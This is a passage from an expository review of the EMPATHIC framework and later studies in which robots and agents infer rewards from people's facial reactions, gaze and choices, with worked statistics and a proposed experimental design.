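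EMPATHIC first pays observers so that their reward function, $R^{\mathcal H}$, is close to one the experimenter knows, which makes it possible to train a mapping from reactions to rewards. In the second stage, the agent uses this mapping to infer unknown rewards from people's reactions. This works only if people react similarly to gains and losses in both stages. Cui and colleagues assume that $R^{\mathcal H}$ stays constant but allow reactions to change with a person's expectations. For example, a person who frowns at the first crash may not frown at the tenth, even though it costs just as much.

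### Seventeen people and a bad taxi

The training task, Robotaxi, is a computer game on an 8-by-8 grid. A yellow bus gets a reward of +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock, −5 for hitting a parked car and 0 for any other step. The map starts with two objects of each kind. An object disappears when the bus reaches it, and another of the same kind appears somewhere else two steps later. An episode lasts 200 steps, and in each step the bus goes straight, turns left or turns right.

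Cui and colleagues programmed the bus to drive badly. At the start and after every pickup, it chose at random whether to aim for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and it usually took the shortest route to its target. At every step, it also had a 10% chance of choosing again. Each new choice had a one in three chance of keeping the same target, so the chance of at least one change on a five-step route is $1 - (1 - 0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{3})^5$, or about 29%. The researchers guessed that people would react more if the bus seemed to have a plan but occasionally abandoned it.

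If the bus collects the three kinds of object equally often, it earns (6 − 1 − 5)/3 = 0 per pickup on average. Two out of three pickups then lose money, so a mapping that always predicts a loss would get the sign right 67% of the time.

The observers received $12 to lease the bus for three episodes at $4 each, so they kept whatever it earned. The rewards corresponded to dollars, with $6 for a passenger and fines of $1 and $5. The instructions explained the payments, but the observers were not asked to react or teach.

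Money in an experiment can feel abstract, and the researchers used several devices to make people care about it:

- **Poker chips.** Each person held chips worth their current total. The researchers added or removed chips after each episode, and the person exchanged them for a gift card at the end.
- **A choice of vehicle.** Observers picked a vehicle before each episode. Unknown to them, this changed only its appearance.
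- **A practice drive.** Observers first drove the bus themselves, with no effect on their pay. This taught them the game, so that their reactions would not change later simply because they had begun to understand it.

Cui and colleagues describe the reasons for the chips and the choice of vehicle as speculative, and they did not compare observers with and without them. The labels also depend on the assumption that money dominated what observers felt. Each crash is labeled −5 even if the observer finds it funny. If many observers laugh at crashes, the mapping, unlike a rule that rewards smiles, can learn that laughter often accompanies a loss.

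The 17 observers were mostly computer science students aged 18 to 28 (average age 20). Fourteen had studied or worked on AI. Each watched alone in an isolated room, which removed the friends, phones and passersby that complicated the hallway study. Fourteen of the 17 also watched a robot arm sort cans, under a similar payment rule. Such a narrow group makes the reactions easier to model but provides little evidence about how older people or people less familiar with robots react. The researchers warn that a mapping may behave unexpectedly with people poorly represented in the training data.

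### Can people read the rewards?

Before training a network, the six authors tried the task themselves. Each of them watched part of one episode from every observer, with the face enlarged beside the game. Colored blocks hid what the objects were, and a green circle replaced the bus. The author had to use the observer's reactions to rank the three hidden objects by reward. The circle's movement revealed little about the ranking, since the bus aimed for all three kinds of object equally often.

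They scored each ranking with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (chance) to 1 (identical). With three objects there are three pairs to put in order, and

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{3}$$

Seventeen episodes give 51 pairs per author, so the average tau also shows how many pairs the authors got right on average. Guessing would get about 25 or 26 right.

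| Author | Average tau | Pairs in the right order (calculated) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.569 | 40 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.216 | 31 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.098 | 28 | 0.319 |
| 4 | −0.176 | 21 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 0.255 | 32 | 0.123 |
| 6 | 0.294 | 33 | 0.059 |
| Average | 0.209 | 31 | 0.078 |

Five of the six did better than guessing, but only the best result was statistically significant. It remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests (six) to give 0.0083. Cui and colleagues conclude that the reactions contain enough information to rank the rewards and that people differ in how well they use it. The best author's 40 correct pairs support this, though the best of six scores probably overstates that person's ability somewhat. The other five authors found the faces hard to read even though they had designed the experiment and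 knew that the three rewards were +6, −1 and −5.

### Smiles, frowns and timing

The authors noticed that seven gestures had helped them: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, headshakes and eye-rolls. Two of them then marked in the videos when each gesture started and stopped, and whether it looked positive, negative or neutral. They did this without watching the game, so its events could not influence their judgment. The authors did not measure agreement between the two annotators, because they meant the labels only as an aid in training. The patterns in these annotations are therefore exploratory.

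For each kind of gesture, the researchers counted the rewards and penalties that occurred shortly before and after it began. Frowns tended to go with penalties and nods with passengers. In both cases, the association was strongest for events about 1.5 seconds before the gesture.

Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events, so rewarding the bus for every smile would have taught it very little. Cui and colleagues note that their setting may be unusual in this respect, but earlier research gives reason to expect the same elsewhere. For *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) filmed people during a frustrating experience and while watching a delightful video. They report that more than 90% smiled when frustrated. Human judges did worse than chance at classifying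 these smiles, while a program that analyzed how a smile develops over time separated frustrated from delighted smiles with 92% accuracy.

So a smile may still be informative if a model has access to its timing and the rest of the face. But Hoque and colleagues found that acted expressions were much easier for a computer to classify than natural ones. This is another reason not to expect a model that works on trainers' deliberate smiles to work on observers.

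The penalties of −1 and −5 were hard to tell apart because their counts followed nearly the same pattern around most gestures, even though −5 cost the observer five times as much. Single gestures seem to show whether an event was good or bad but not how bad it was. The size of the penalty matters when a taxi's quickest route to a passenger goes through a roadblock. If the passenger is worth +6, taking that route is worthwhile at a penalty of −1 but leaves a net reward of only 1 at −5.

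The wide range of reaction times, from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it, comes from the same counts. But the counts can't show which event caused a reaction, so a frown shortly before one crash may be a late response to an earlier one.

*Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022) reports quicker and longer reactions from 23 people who taught a robot arm to unpack boxes and then watched it drop one. On average, the first visible change in a person's face came 0.5 seconds after the error became obvious, and the reaction lasted 11.78 seconds. The delay is shorter than the 1.5 seconds for frowns and nods partly because it was measured to any change in the face, including one too small for an annotator to name. Such a long reaction would cause trouble in a game with frequent pickups, because it could still be on the person's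 face when the next event happens.

A frown was one of the better signs of a penalty in Robotaxi, but in the robot arm study, the action unit that lowers the brow was the only one of 17 whose intensity did not differ significantly between moments with and without an error. This may be because a dropped box is a sudden surprise, while a bus heading for a parked car gives people time to disapprove. The studies also measured frowns differently, one with software and the other by eye.

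### From video to a reward class

The reaction mapping takes as input 35 measurements of facial action units that OpenFace provides for each video frame, and another 54 numbers from the head-movement analysis that detects nods and headshakes. It then merges short runs of frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement, so a brief twitch of the eyebrow is preserved, whereas an average would dilute it.

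Each training example is a window of 13 merged frames, labeled with the reward of the event. Cui and colleagues chose the window by random search, which tries many random combinations of settings and keeps the one with the lowest error. The search could include frames from as early as 2.8 seconds before the event, but the best combination used none of them. Its window starts at the event and covers the next 12 merged frames. This doesn't prove that reactions before the event are useless, since the search varied many settings at once on little data. The head movement measurements also cover the previous 50 video frames, about 1.7 seconds, so the window still includes some movement from before the event. Because the window extends past the event, the mapping can estimate the reward only after a fixed delay.

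The network compresses the 13 × 35 = 455 facial numbers to 64 and the 13 × 54 = 702 head-motion numbers to 32. It then passes the combined 96 numbers through several more layers, and ends with one output for each of the three rewards. Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,y \cdot \log \operatorname{softmax}(z) \;-\; \lambda_1\, y_{\text{bin}} \cdot \log \operatorname{softmax}(z_{\text{bin}}) \;+\; \lambda_2\, \lVert a - o \rVert_2$$

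In the first part, $z$ holds the three outputs and $y$ marks the true reward. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is low when the true reward has a high probability.

The second part does the same with two classes, good and bad, by treating −1 and −5 as one. The weight $\lambda_1$ is 2. Without this part, the loss would be the same for mistaking a parked car for a roadblock as for mistaking it for a passenger. Suppose the bus hits a parked car and the network gives the correct reward, −5, a probability of only 0.2. The next table shows the loss for two ways of dividing the other 0.8, assuming the probability of "bad" is the sum of the probabilities of −1 and −5.

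| Probability of −5, −1 and +6 | First part | Second part, times 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.45 | 2.06 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.61 | 1.83 | 3.44 |

Mistaking the crash for a smaller loss is now a much smaller error than mistaking it for a gain. Because observers reacted so similarly to the two penalties, the network is more likely to learn the sign of the reward than its exact amount.

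The third part, with weight $\lambda_2 = 1$, trains the network on a side task, predicting the annotators' labels $a$ from the same window. There are ten labels for each merged frame, 130 in total, and $o$ contains the network's predictions. This side task encourages the network to form internal features that correspond to gestures such as nods and frowns, instead of memorizing accidental details of the training videos. Only training requires annotations, so a new observer needs no annotator.

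Memorization is a serious risk because the network has about 107,000 adjustable weights, based on the published layer sizes, while three episodes from each of the 17 observers contain only 10,200 time steps. Most of the information about rewards comes from the minority of those steps with a pickup. As a further precaution, the researchers used dropout, randomly switching off about 63% of the units in the network's hidden layers during each round of training.

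They also set aside one episode per observer for the final evaluation and used the other two to choose the settings. When they tested a combination of settings on one person, the training data included part of another episode from the same person, so the search favored settings that work for faces already in the training data. In these comparisons, the full model had a lower average loss than versions without the side task, without head movement or without facial action units, so each seems to help.

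### Leaving out the game

The network receives no information about the bus's position or latest action. Cui and colleagues left out the task's states and actions so that the same mapping could work for other tasks, such as sorting cans.

Leaving the game out of the network's input also forces the network to rely on the reactions. In Robotaxi, the object that the bus hits determines the reward exactly. A network that could identify the object would get every training label right without using the face, and it would have learned nothing useful for a new task.

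The drawback is that the mapping can't use context to interpret an ambiguous expression. If two observers' faces move identically, one after a pickup and the other after a crash, the mapping must give both the same estimate. A person watching the same scene could easily tell the two reactions apart by what had just happened.

The mapping also has no class for a reward of 0, so it can only estimate whether something was good or bad once something good or bad has happened. This is a minor restriction in Robotaxi, because the agent can detect that it has hit an object without knowing the object's reward. In tasks without such clear events, another part of the system would have to determine when an estimate is needed. The Mario predictor has the same unsolved problem for the moments between keypresses.

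### What the network could not learn

A network that learns directly from video might pick up details that OpenFace misses. Cui and colleagues tried this with a convolutional and a recurrent network, much like the Mario predictor. Even on the training data, the model's loss never fell below that of ignoring the video and always predicting how common each reward was. The researchers suspect that they could not search enough settings for such a large model and may have had too little data. The Mario predictor had more than 200,000 labeled clips, so the comparison is better evidence about the amount of data than about the design.

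They also tried to predict other quantities from the reactions, since a frown can fit an action value or an advantage better than the immediate reward. If faces reflect such judgments, these quantities should make better labels, and they would also give every step a label instead of only the steps with a pickup. The researchers tested six of them:

- the action value under the best possible policy, and under the policy the bus actually followed
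- the advantage under each of these two policies
- whether the action was optimal, as a yes or no
- "surprise", which they defined as the action value under the bus's policy minus the action value under the best policy.

In all six cases, the network's errors on other data rose as soon as it began to fit the training data, and it never did better than always predicting the average label.

Cui and colleagues suspect a problem they call time-aliasing, in which neighboring training examples have nearly identical inputs but different labels. Suppose the bus is driving toward a passenger and then turns away. The first step is optimal and the next is not, so the labels are "yes" and "no". But the steps are so close together that their windows contain mostly the same video. The network can fit both labels only by memorizing tiny differences that don't help on new data. This is less of a problem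 when the labels are rewards, because steps with a reward of 0, which are left out of training, usually separate one pickup from the next.

The researchers suggest that the method may also have failed because they calculated the long-term values as if the game went on forever, although it stops after 200 steps. If they used the same discount factor as for planning the bus's route, 0.95, this can explain only part of the failure. Steps that never happen would get about 60% of the weight in the calculation when ten steps are left ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), but only about 5% when 60 are left, so the labels for most of an episode would be nearly unaffected.

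A third explanation is that people's faces don't follow these quantities from step to step. An observer may watch several ordinary moves with a neutral expression and react only when money is gained or lost. Better labels would not help then, because most windows would contain no reaction to learn from. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from time-aliasing. It is also a poor test of long-term judgments, since actions in Robotaxi have no large long-term effect on the return. The success with immediate rewards therefore shows which labels worked for this game and this amount of data, but not whether people react to rewards, values or advantages.

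Cui and colleagues (2020) offer the face images on request for research use, along with a reward and an optimality label for each time step. Other researchers could use this data to test their explanation by training only on steps several seconds apart, so that the windows no longer overlap.

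## Using the mapping to infer rewards and rank behavior

For each window of video, EMPATHIC's reaction mapping outputs a probability for each of the three possible rewards. A single prediction is too unreliable to act on, so in the second stage the agent combines predictions from many events.

In Robotaxi, the agent is given the rewards for the three kinds of object (+6, −1 and −5) but not which reward belongs to which kind. There are six ways to match them, and Cui and colleagues call each one a reward ranking. The agent keeps a probability for each ranking, updates all six probabilities after each pickup, and follows a nearly optimal policy for the ranking that is currently most likely.

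### Updating the six rankings

Let $m$ be a ranking, $q$ the object that the bus has just hit and $x$ the observer's reaction. The update is a form of Bayes' rule:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

$P(m)$ is the ranking's probability before the event. Each ranking gives the object a specific reward, and $P(q \mid x, m)$ is the probability that the mapping gave to that reward. The agent multiplies the two for each ranking, then rescales the six results to add up to 1.

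In an example with invented numbers, the bus hits a parked car and the observer frowns. The mapping assigns a probability of 0.5 to −5, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to +6. Then the bus picks up a passenger and the observer nods, and the mapping assigns 0.5 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to −5. The agent initially treats the rankings as equally likely.

| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Start | After the crash | After the passenger |
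|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.352 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.211 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.211 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.085 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.056 |

The correct ranking, in the first row, ties with the third row after the crash because both give a parked car a reward of −5. The passenger breaks the tie. The first row's product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and dividing it by the sum of all six products, 0.355, gives a probability of 0.352. The bus now heads for passengers, although the agent gives the correct ranking a probability of only 35%. The agent is more confident (56%) that passengers are the best target, because the second row also puts them first.

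Reactions to passenger pickups can never distinguish the first two rows, because both make a passenger worth +6. Only reactions to hitting roadblocks and parked cars can do that, and a bus that has learned to head for passengers rarely hits either. The agent acts on its best guess and does not hit obstacles just to learn their reward values.

### What the update takes for granted

To derive the rule, Cui and colleagues assume that $P(x \mid m) = P(x)$, meaning that if you don't know what the bus hit, knowing the observer's ranking doesn't help you predict the reaction. This is reasonable when the bus hits all three kinds of object equally often. It fails in live learning, where a bus that mostly picks up passengers will please an observer who earns $6 for each one and annoy an observer who pays for them.

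The calculation can survive this. What the agent really needs is how likely the reaction would be if the reward were $r$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x \mid r) \propto \frac{P(r \mid x)}{P(r)}$$

where $P(r \mid x)$ is the mapping's output and $P(r)$ is how common that reward was in the training data. If the three rewards were equally common in training, the division changes nothing and the agent can use the mapping's output as it is, however the bus drives later. The bad taxi in the training episodes aimed for each kind of object equally often, so this should be roughly true. With lopsided training data, the agent would have to do the division, or it would tend to assign the commonest reward to whatever it hit most.

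Multiplying the readings together also treats each one as independent evidence. Suppose the mapping wrongly classifies an observer's resting face as displeasure, and assigns −5 a probability of 0.5 and +6 a probability of 0.2 at every passenger. Each such reading multiplies the odds of the last row of the table over the first by 2.5, so ten readings multiply them by $2.5^{10}$, or about 9,500. The agent would then be very confident in the wrong row, although all ten readings come from the same mistake.

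The rule also assumes that a reward produces the same kind of reaction throughout a session. *REACT* (2024), which contributes two datasets of how people react to robots and evaluate them over time, reports preliminary evidence that the history of an interaction matters for interpreting a reaction. If an observer's reactions fade, the mapping will infer different rewards for similar events, with no way to correct for the change.

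### Held-out episodes from familiar people

For the first test, Cui and colleagues used the one episode per observer that they had held out of training. They started from equal probabilities, updated them using all the reactions in an episode, and compared the most likely ranking with the correct one using Kendall's tau. Because training a neural network involves chance, they trained the network four times and averaged the results.

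The rankings were significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024). They were still better than guessing when training left out the side task of predicting annotators' gesture labels, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207). Someone building a similar system could therefore skip the slow work of labeling gestures by hand.

The network had already trained on most of two other episodes from each of these people, so it may have learned some of their personal habits. Repeating the test after removing each person's other episodes from the training data would have shown how much this helped. It would also have tested Cui and colleagues' unexamined prediction that one mapping will be useful for everyone but a mapping trained for a particular person or task will work better.

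They also ran the mapping on the episodes that the six authors had watched to try to infer the rewards themselves. With a few exceptions, it did well on the observers the authors had read easily and badly on those they had found hard to read. Some observers probably show less on their faces, in which case a better network would not help much with them.

### Starting from the wrong belief

A designer with a hunch about the rewards may give one ranking a higher initial probability. To test what happens when the hunch is wrong, Cui and colleagues pooled the mapping's readings from the held-out episodes and drew from them at random, updating the probabilities of the six rankings after each draw. They repeated this 100 times for each of six sets of initial probabilities. One set was uniform, and the others favored the correct ranking, its reverse, or the ranking that puts passengers first but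 swaps the two penalties.

The correct ranking eventually became the most likely one from four of the six starting points. The hardest start to recover from gave a probability of 0.9 to the ranking with the penalties swapped. The arithmetic explains why this nearly correct belief is harder to fix than a completely wrong one. In both cases the correct ranking starts with a probability of 0.02, so the favored ranking is 45 times as likely. The table shows how many events it would take to overturn those odds, first with the invented readings from the example and then with a more realistic pair in which the two penalties look nearly alike.

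| Ranking that starts at 0.9 | Events that count against it | Change in the odds per event | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse | Passengers and parked cars | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 5 |
| Penalties swapped | Roadblocks and parked cars | 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 | 8 |
| Penalties swapped, similar reactions | Roadblocks and parked cars | 0.40/0.35 = 1.14 | 29 |

The last row is closest to what the annotations of people's gestures showed.

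Cui and colleagues found that the agent recovers faster if each reading carries more weight, though this would also make every misreading do more harm. They recommend starting with a uniform belief unless the designer has a good reason to choose another. A real observer might be harder to learn from than in this simulation, which pooled readings from many people and so diluted the effect of anyone whose face the mapping misread. The bus in the recordings also kept hitting all three kinds of object, whereas a live agent that started with the penalties swapped would head for passengers and so rarely see evidence against its belief.

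### Ten live sessions at home

For the live test, Cui and colleagues trained one mapping on all the data from the first stage and used it to guide the bus while ten new people each watched one episode. The pandemic prevented normal laboratory work, so the researchers recruited friends and ran the sessions in their own homes. They did not pay the observers or give them a practice drive.

This removed observers' main reason to care whether the bus hit a parked car, and Cui and colleagues suspect that it made the results worse. It could also have made them better, since friends of the researchers may have known what the project was about and exaggerated their frowns to help the bus.

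In nine of the ten sessions, the bus finished with a positive return and did better than a random policy. In eight, the difference from the random policy was significant. The reported p-value from a binomial test is 0.0134, close to the probability of at least nine heads in ten coin tosses (0.011). From a uniform start, an agent that learned nothing from the face would have no basis for preferring passengers, so the returns are fair evidence that the reactions guided the bus. Ten sessions are too few to estimate how often the method would work.

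The paper gives two different accounts of what the agent had learned by the end. According to the main text, rankings that lead to optimal behavior had the highest probability in 7 of 10 sessions. According to the appendix, in 3 of 10 sessions the agent's belief settled, with low uncertainty, on the two rankings that put passengers first.

Both can be true, because the first count asks which ranking was ahead and the second also asks how sure the agent was. Cui and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy:

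$$H = -\sum_m P(m) \ln P(m)$$

Entropy is 0 when one ranking has all the probability, 0.69 when two share it equally, and 1.79 when all six do. In the worked example, the correct ranking is the most probable after two events, but the entropy is still 1.60, so that session would count toward the seven but not the three. The three settled sessions must be among the seven. In the other four, the right kind of ranking was the most probable, but the agent remained uncertain.

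The reference value of 0.69 for "low" entropy also makes sense, because a passenger pickup can't distinguish between the two rankings that put passengers first. An agent that has correctly learned to pick up passengers may therefore remain uncertain about the penalties for the rest of the session.

In at least two of the nine successful sessions, the ranking judged most likely at the end would not lead to optimal driving. The bus may have earned its money earlier in those sessions, before a few misread reactions changed its target. If so, a longer session could have ended with a lower return. The agent acted on the most likely ranking however narrow its lead, so a stray smile from the observer could change what it pursued.

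### From a taxi to a robot arm

The third test applied the mapping to a different task. Fourteen of the original observers had also watched a robot arm sort cans, in episodes of less than 20 seconds. Each saw seven of eight fixed movements, which the researchers had programmed by manually guiding the arm.

Cui and colleagues changed the mapping in two ways. First, they trained it without the part of the loss that separates the three Robotaxi rewards, because those values don't apply to a task that gives +2 for a can and −1 for anything else. They kept only the output for good or bad, which they call a positivity score. Second, they averaged this score over the entire episode, because they expected people to react to a whole movement, such as picking up a bottle and putting it in the bin, which lasts much longer than the mapping's video window. Averaging assumes that all of a person's reactions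 to a movement reflect a single opinion of it.

Averaging again over the people who had watched each movement gave these scores:

| What the robot handled | Mean positivity scores |
|---|---|
| A bottle followed by a can | 0.163 |
| A can only | 0.156 (Waterloo brand), 0.138 (white), 0.087 (yellow) |
| A bottle only | 0.107 |
| A box | 0.097 (brown), 0.073 (green), 0.045 (white) |

The order of the eight scores correlated with the order of the returns (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). The three highest scores were for movements involving a can, though the yellow can scored below a bottle and a box.

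A robot could use the scores to choose between two movements that people have watched, but not to decide whether a single movement was acceptable. If the scores are probabilities, the mapping rated even the best movement as much more likely to be bad than good. One reason may be that most of a 20-second episode passes before anything reaches the bin, and observers have little to react to until then.

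Averaging also makes the scores more reliable. With fourteen people watching seven episodes each, there are up to 98 viewings, or about 12 for each movement. If the errors in those viewings are independent, averaging 12 of them makes the error about 3.5 times smaller. A robot at home with one owner would have to repeat the same movement many times to get an equally reliable score, and by then the owner's reactions would probably have changed.

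All 14 people had also supplied training data, so only the task was new. The live test used new people but a familiar task. Neither test shows what happens when both are new, as they would be for a robot just starting work in someone's kitchen. The arm's movements were also fixed in advance, so it learned nothing from its scores.

A mapping that needs no information about the task can also be used in ways its designers don't want. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could apply it to people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, to infer their beliefs or make the messages more persuasive.

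The following year, Cui, Zhang and colleagues presented a video of the live learning in *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. The accompanying paper repeats the 2020 results without new experiments. In it, they name the single training task and the similarity of the test tasks as the main limitations, and propose adding gaze, gestures and the sounds people make.

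### Later mappings

Qiping Zhang, a co-lead author on EMPATHIC, later worked on a mapping whose labels come from people's opinions instead of their earnings. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi et al., 2023), 60 people in virtual reality headsets followed a robot through a simulated warehouse. The robot alternated between leading them efficiently for 40 seconds and either spinning on the spot or going in the wrong direction for 20 seconds.

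The simulation froze shortly before and after each change in the robot's behavior. The participant then rated the robot's competence, how surprising its behavior was and how clear its intentions were, each from 1 to 5. These ratings are explicit feedback, but the model needs them only in training. Asking participants directly also avoids the assumption that money determines what they feel. The headset recorded 73 measurements of the eyes and lips as well as the direction of gaze, and the researchers combined these with the positions of the robot, the people and the obstacles.

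Each model predicted ratings from a person whose data it had not seen and was scored with F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both false alarms and misses. The average F1 was 0.25 for predicting the exact rating and 0.62 for predicting only whether the rating was low. Part of this rise comes from having two classes instead of five, which also raises the score for guessing, but the result fits the pattern in Robotaxi, where the sign of a reward was easier to recover than its size. These models used the face together with the navigation data, so the scores don't show how well the face alone works for new people.

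The sessions lasted up to 40 minutes, long enough to check whether reactions become harder to interpret over time. Human judges who guessed the ratings from replays made about as many errors on late samples as on early ones. This somewhat supports the assumption that *REACT* questions, although the judges could often use the robot's movements as well as the face.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a real robot in two indoor spaces at Yale University, where 45 passersby agreed to follow it. They left out facial expressions, partly because the robot's cameras often couldn't capture them. A model trained only on the virtual data recognized low competence ratings in these real settings with an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.61 for a model trained on real data, although both scores varied widely from person to person. So a mapping learned in simulation can work in a real building, but this one relied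 on where people walked and looked. The researchers suggest using such predictions as immediate rewards, but they did not train a robot on them.

*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same virtual data to change what a robot does. Its model is a network of causes and effects, such as how the robot's distance from its goal affects the impression of competence. The variables described in the paper concern movement and position, not faces. When the model predicts a poor impression, a search finds the most similar path that should make a better one. In an online study, these changes raised people's competence ratings of the robot's poor behavior by 83%. The model's F1 scores were 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clear intentions. These are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.62, because Diehl and colleagues count a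 middle rating of 3 as low and Zhang and colleagues do not.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) also used a learned mapping, from brain signals to rewards, to train a policy from start to finish. A decoder turned people's neural responses into frequent rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it without hitting obstacles. The resulting policy clearly outperformed one trained on a rare task reward and did about as well as one trained on a detailed, hand-written reward. Brain signals raise the same question of what a response means, and the observer has to wear sensors, which is much less convenient than using a camera.

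Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, found implicit feedback in what people do instead of how they look. In their experiment, a person and a robot assemble pizzas together, and the person can press buttons to evaluate the robot. The robot also learns from the person's own choices, on the assumption that people usually choose what they prefer:

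$$P(a_H \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,R_H(s, a_H)\bigr)$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's action in state $s$, $R_H$ is its value to them, and $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose the best option. The robot looks for the preferences that make the observed choices and button presses most likely, much as the taxi looks for the ranking that best fits the observer's reactions. In simulations, using both choices and button presses gave better estimates of a person's preferences than using only one, and tests with real users showed a similar trend.

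## What reactions add to explicit feedback and task information

The pizza robot learned a person's preferences better from choices and button presses together than from either alone. A designer deciding whether to add a camera pointed at the person's face needs to know whether facial reactions also improve learning when combined with the robot's other information. Few studies so far have tested this. Some instead compare reactions with guessing, which is an easier test because a robot that can observe its task and receive button presses rarely has to guess.

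### Defining added value

The added value of reactions is the improvement in prediction or learning when facial reactions join the explicit feedback and task information already available. For prediction, it is the drop in uncertainty about the reward:

$$I(R; X \mid E, S) = H(R \mid E, S) - H(R \mid E, S, X)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $X$ the facial reaction, $E$ the explicit feedback and $S$ the state of the task. $H$ is entropy, this time in bits, so a choice between two equally likely rewards has an entropy of 1.

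For learning, the added value is the difference in average return, $J$, after the same amount of a person's time:

$$\Delta J = J(E, S, X) - J(E, S)$$

Information can reduce uncertainty about the reward without raising the return. For example, learning that hitting a parked car carries a larger penalty than hitting a roadblock reduces a taxi's uncertainty, but it raises the return only if the taxi sometimes has to hit one of them.

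A robot can learn a lot or almost nothing from the same frown, depending on what it already knows. Suppose people frown at 60% of a sorting robot's bad picks and 20% of its good ones. Before looking at the face, the robot uses the object and any button presses to estimate the probability that the pick was bad.

| Probability that the pick was bad | Uncertainty before (bits) | Average uncertainty after (bits) | Added value (bits) |
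|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | under 0.01 |

Task information can also make facial reactions more useful. Suppose someone smiles when the robot succeeds at an easy pick, but also when it fails at a hard one, because the failure is funny. If these cases are equally common and the person keeps a straight face otherwise, the robot learns nothing about the reward from a smile alone. If it also knows whether the pick was easy or hard, it can work out the reward exactly from the person's face. So testing reactions alone can either overstate or understate what they would add.

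### An experiment to measure it

The direct test has four groups of people, who all spend the same amount of time with agents that have the same task information. Two of the groups have buttons for giving explicit feedback. A camera records all four groups, but the agent uses the video in only one of the two groups with buttons and one of the two without. The returns in this table are invented.

| | No buttons | Buttons |
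|---|---|---|
| Agent ignores the video | 20 | 60 |
| Agent uses the video | 45 | 62 |

Reactions alone raise the return by 25, from 20 to 45. Added to button presses, they raise it by only 2, because the button presses already contain most of the information in the reactions. A study without the right-hand column would report only the gain of 25.

Filming everyone matters because people may behave differently on camera, and because giving observers buttons makes them trainers. The two groups in each column have the same instructions and equipment, so any difference comes from how the agent uses the video. Ideally, participants wouldn't know which agent they had.

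Another control would be to give the agent video of the wrong person. Extra inputs can raise or lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to what the inputs mean, and mismatched video would reveal this. The people in the test should also be new to the system, unless the product is meant to learn one owner's face. In that case, the time the owner spends training it should count as part of the effort the product requires.

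### How the earlier studies compare

| Study | People | Instruction | Source of labels | Comparison | Trained an agent live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broekens | Not stated | Pose expressions | Designer's rule | No facial feedback | Yes |
| Gordon and colleagues | 18 children | Play a game | Designer's rule | Robot that did not learn | Yes |
| Jaques and colleagues | 28 viewers | Look at sketches | Rule based on 7 people's ratings | Unmodified drawing model | No |
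| Zadok and colleagues | 5 drivers | Explore a maze | Smile detector | Same driver without predicted smiles | No |
| Feng and colleagues | 33 viewers | Rate pictures | Their own ratings | Picture-scoring models without faces | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Speakers in 1,656 calls | Talk to each other | Rating of each call, and a rule for faces | Rating alone, face alone, neither | No |
| Veeriah and colleagues | 1 trained user | Be expressive and press for mistakes | Button presses | Button-only agent | Yes |
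| Li and colleagues | 498 trainers | Press keys; about half also made faces | Keypresses | True and random signs | No (replay) |
| Cui and colleagues | 17 for training, 10 live | Watch | Known payoffs | Chance and a random policy | Yes |

None of the live studies has all four groups. Face valuing comes closest, since it compares a button alone with a button and a face, but the button-only agent could not measure the object it had to grasp. The Mario study replaced keypresses with predictions from faces rather than combining the two. EMPATHIC's live test compared using reactions with driving at random.

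Lee and colleagues tested all four combinations of faces and ratings, though on recordings of people talking to each other. Workers marked the chatbot trained on both as positive 28 percentage points more often than the one trained on ratings alone. The gain over the original chatbot, which did better than the ratings-only one, was about 18 points.

In the follow-up study, once a language model had divided the rating using the transcript, adding a description of the listener's behavior changed positivity by only two points. The transcript may already have contained most of what the listener's behavior revealed. Feng and colleagues found a similarly small gain for pictures. Adding observers' faces to models that already had the prompt and the image raised accuracy by about three points.

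### Adding faces to a survey

Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, compared facial reactions with a demanding form of explicit feedback. Each participant played two games of Space Invaders, in which players shoot at descending enemies, while a program controlled a second spaceship. In one game, the program twice crossed to the participant's side to help while it still had enemies on its own side. In the other, it crossed over to help only after clearing its own side.

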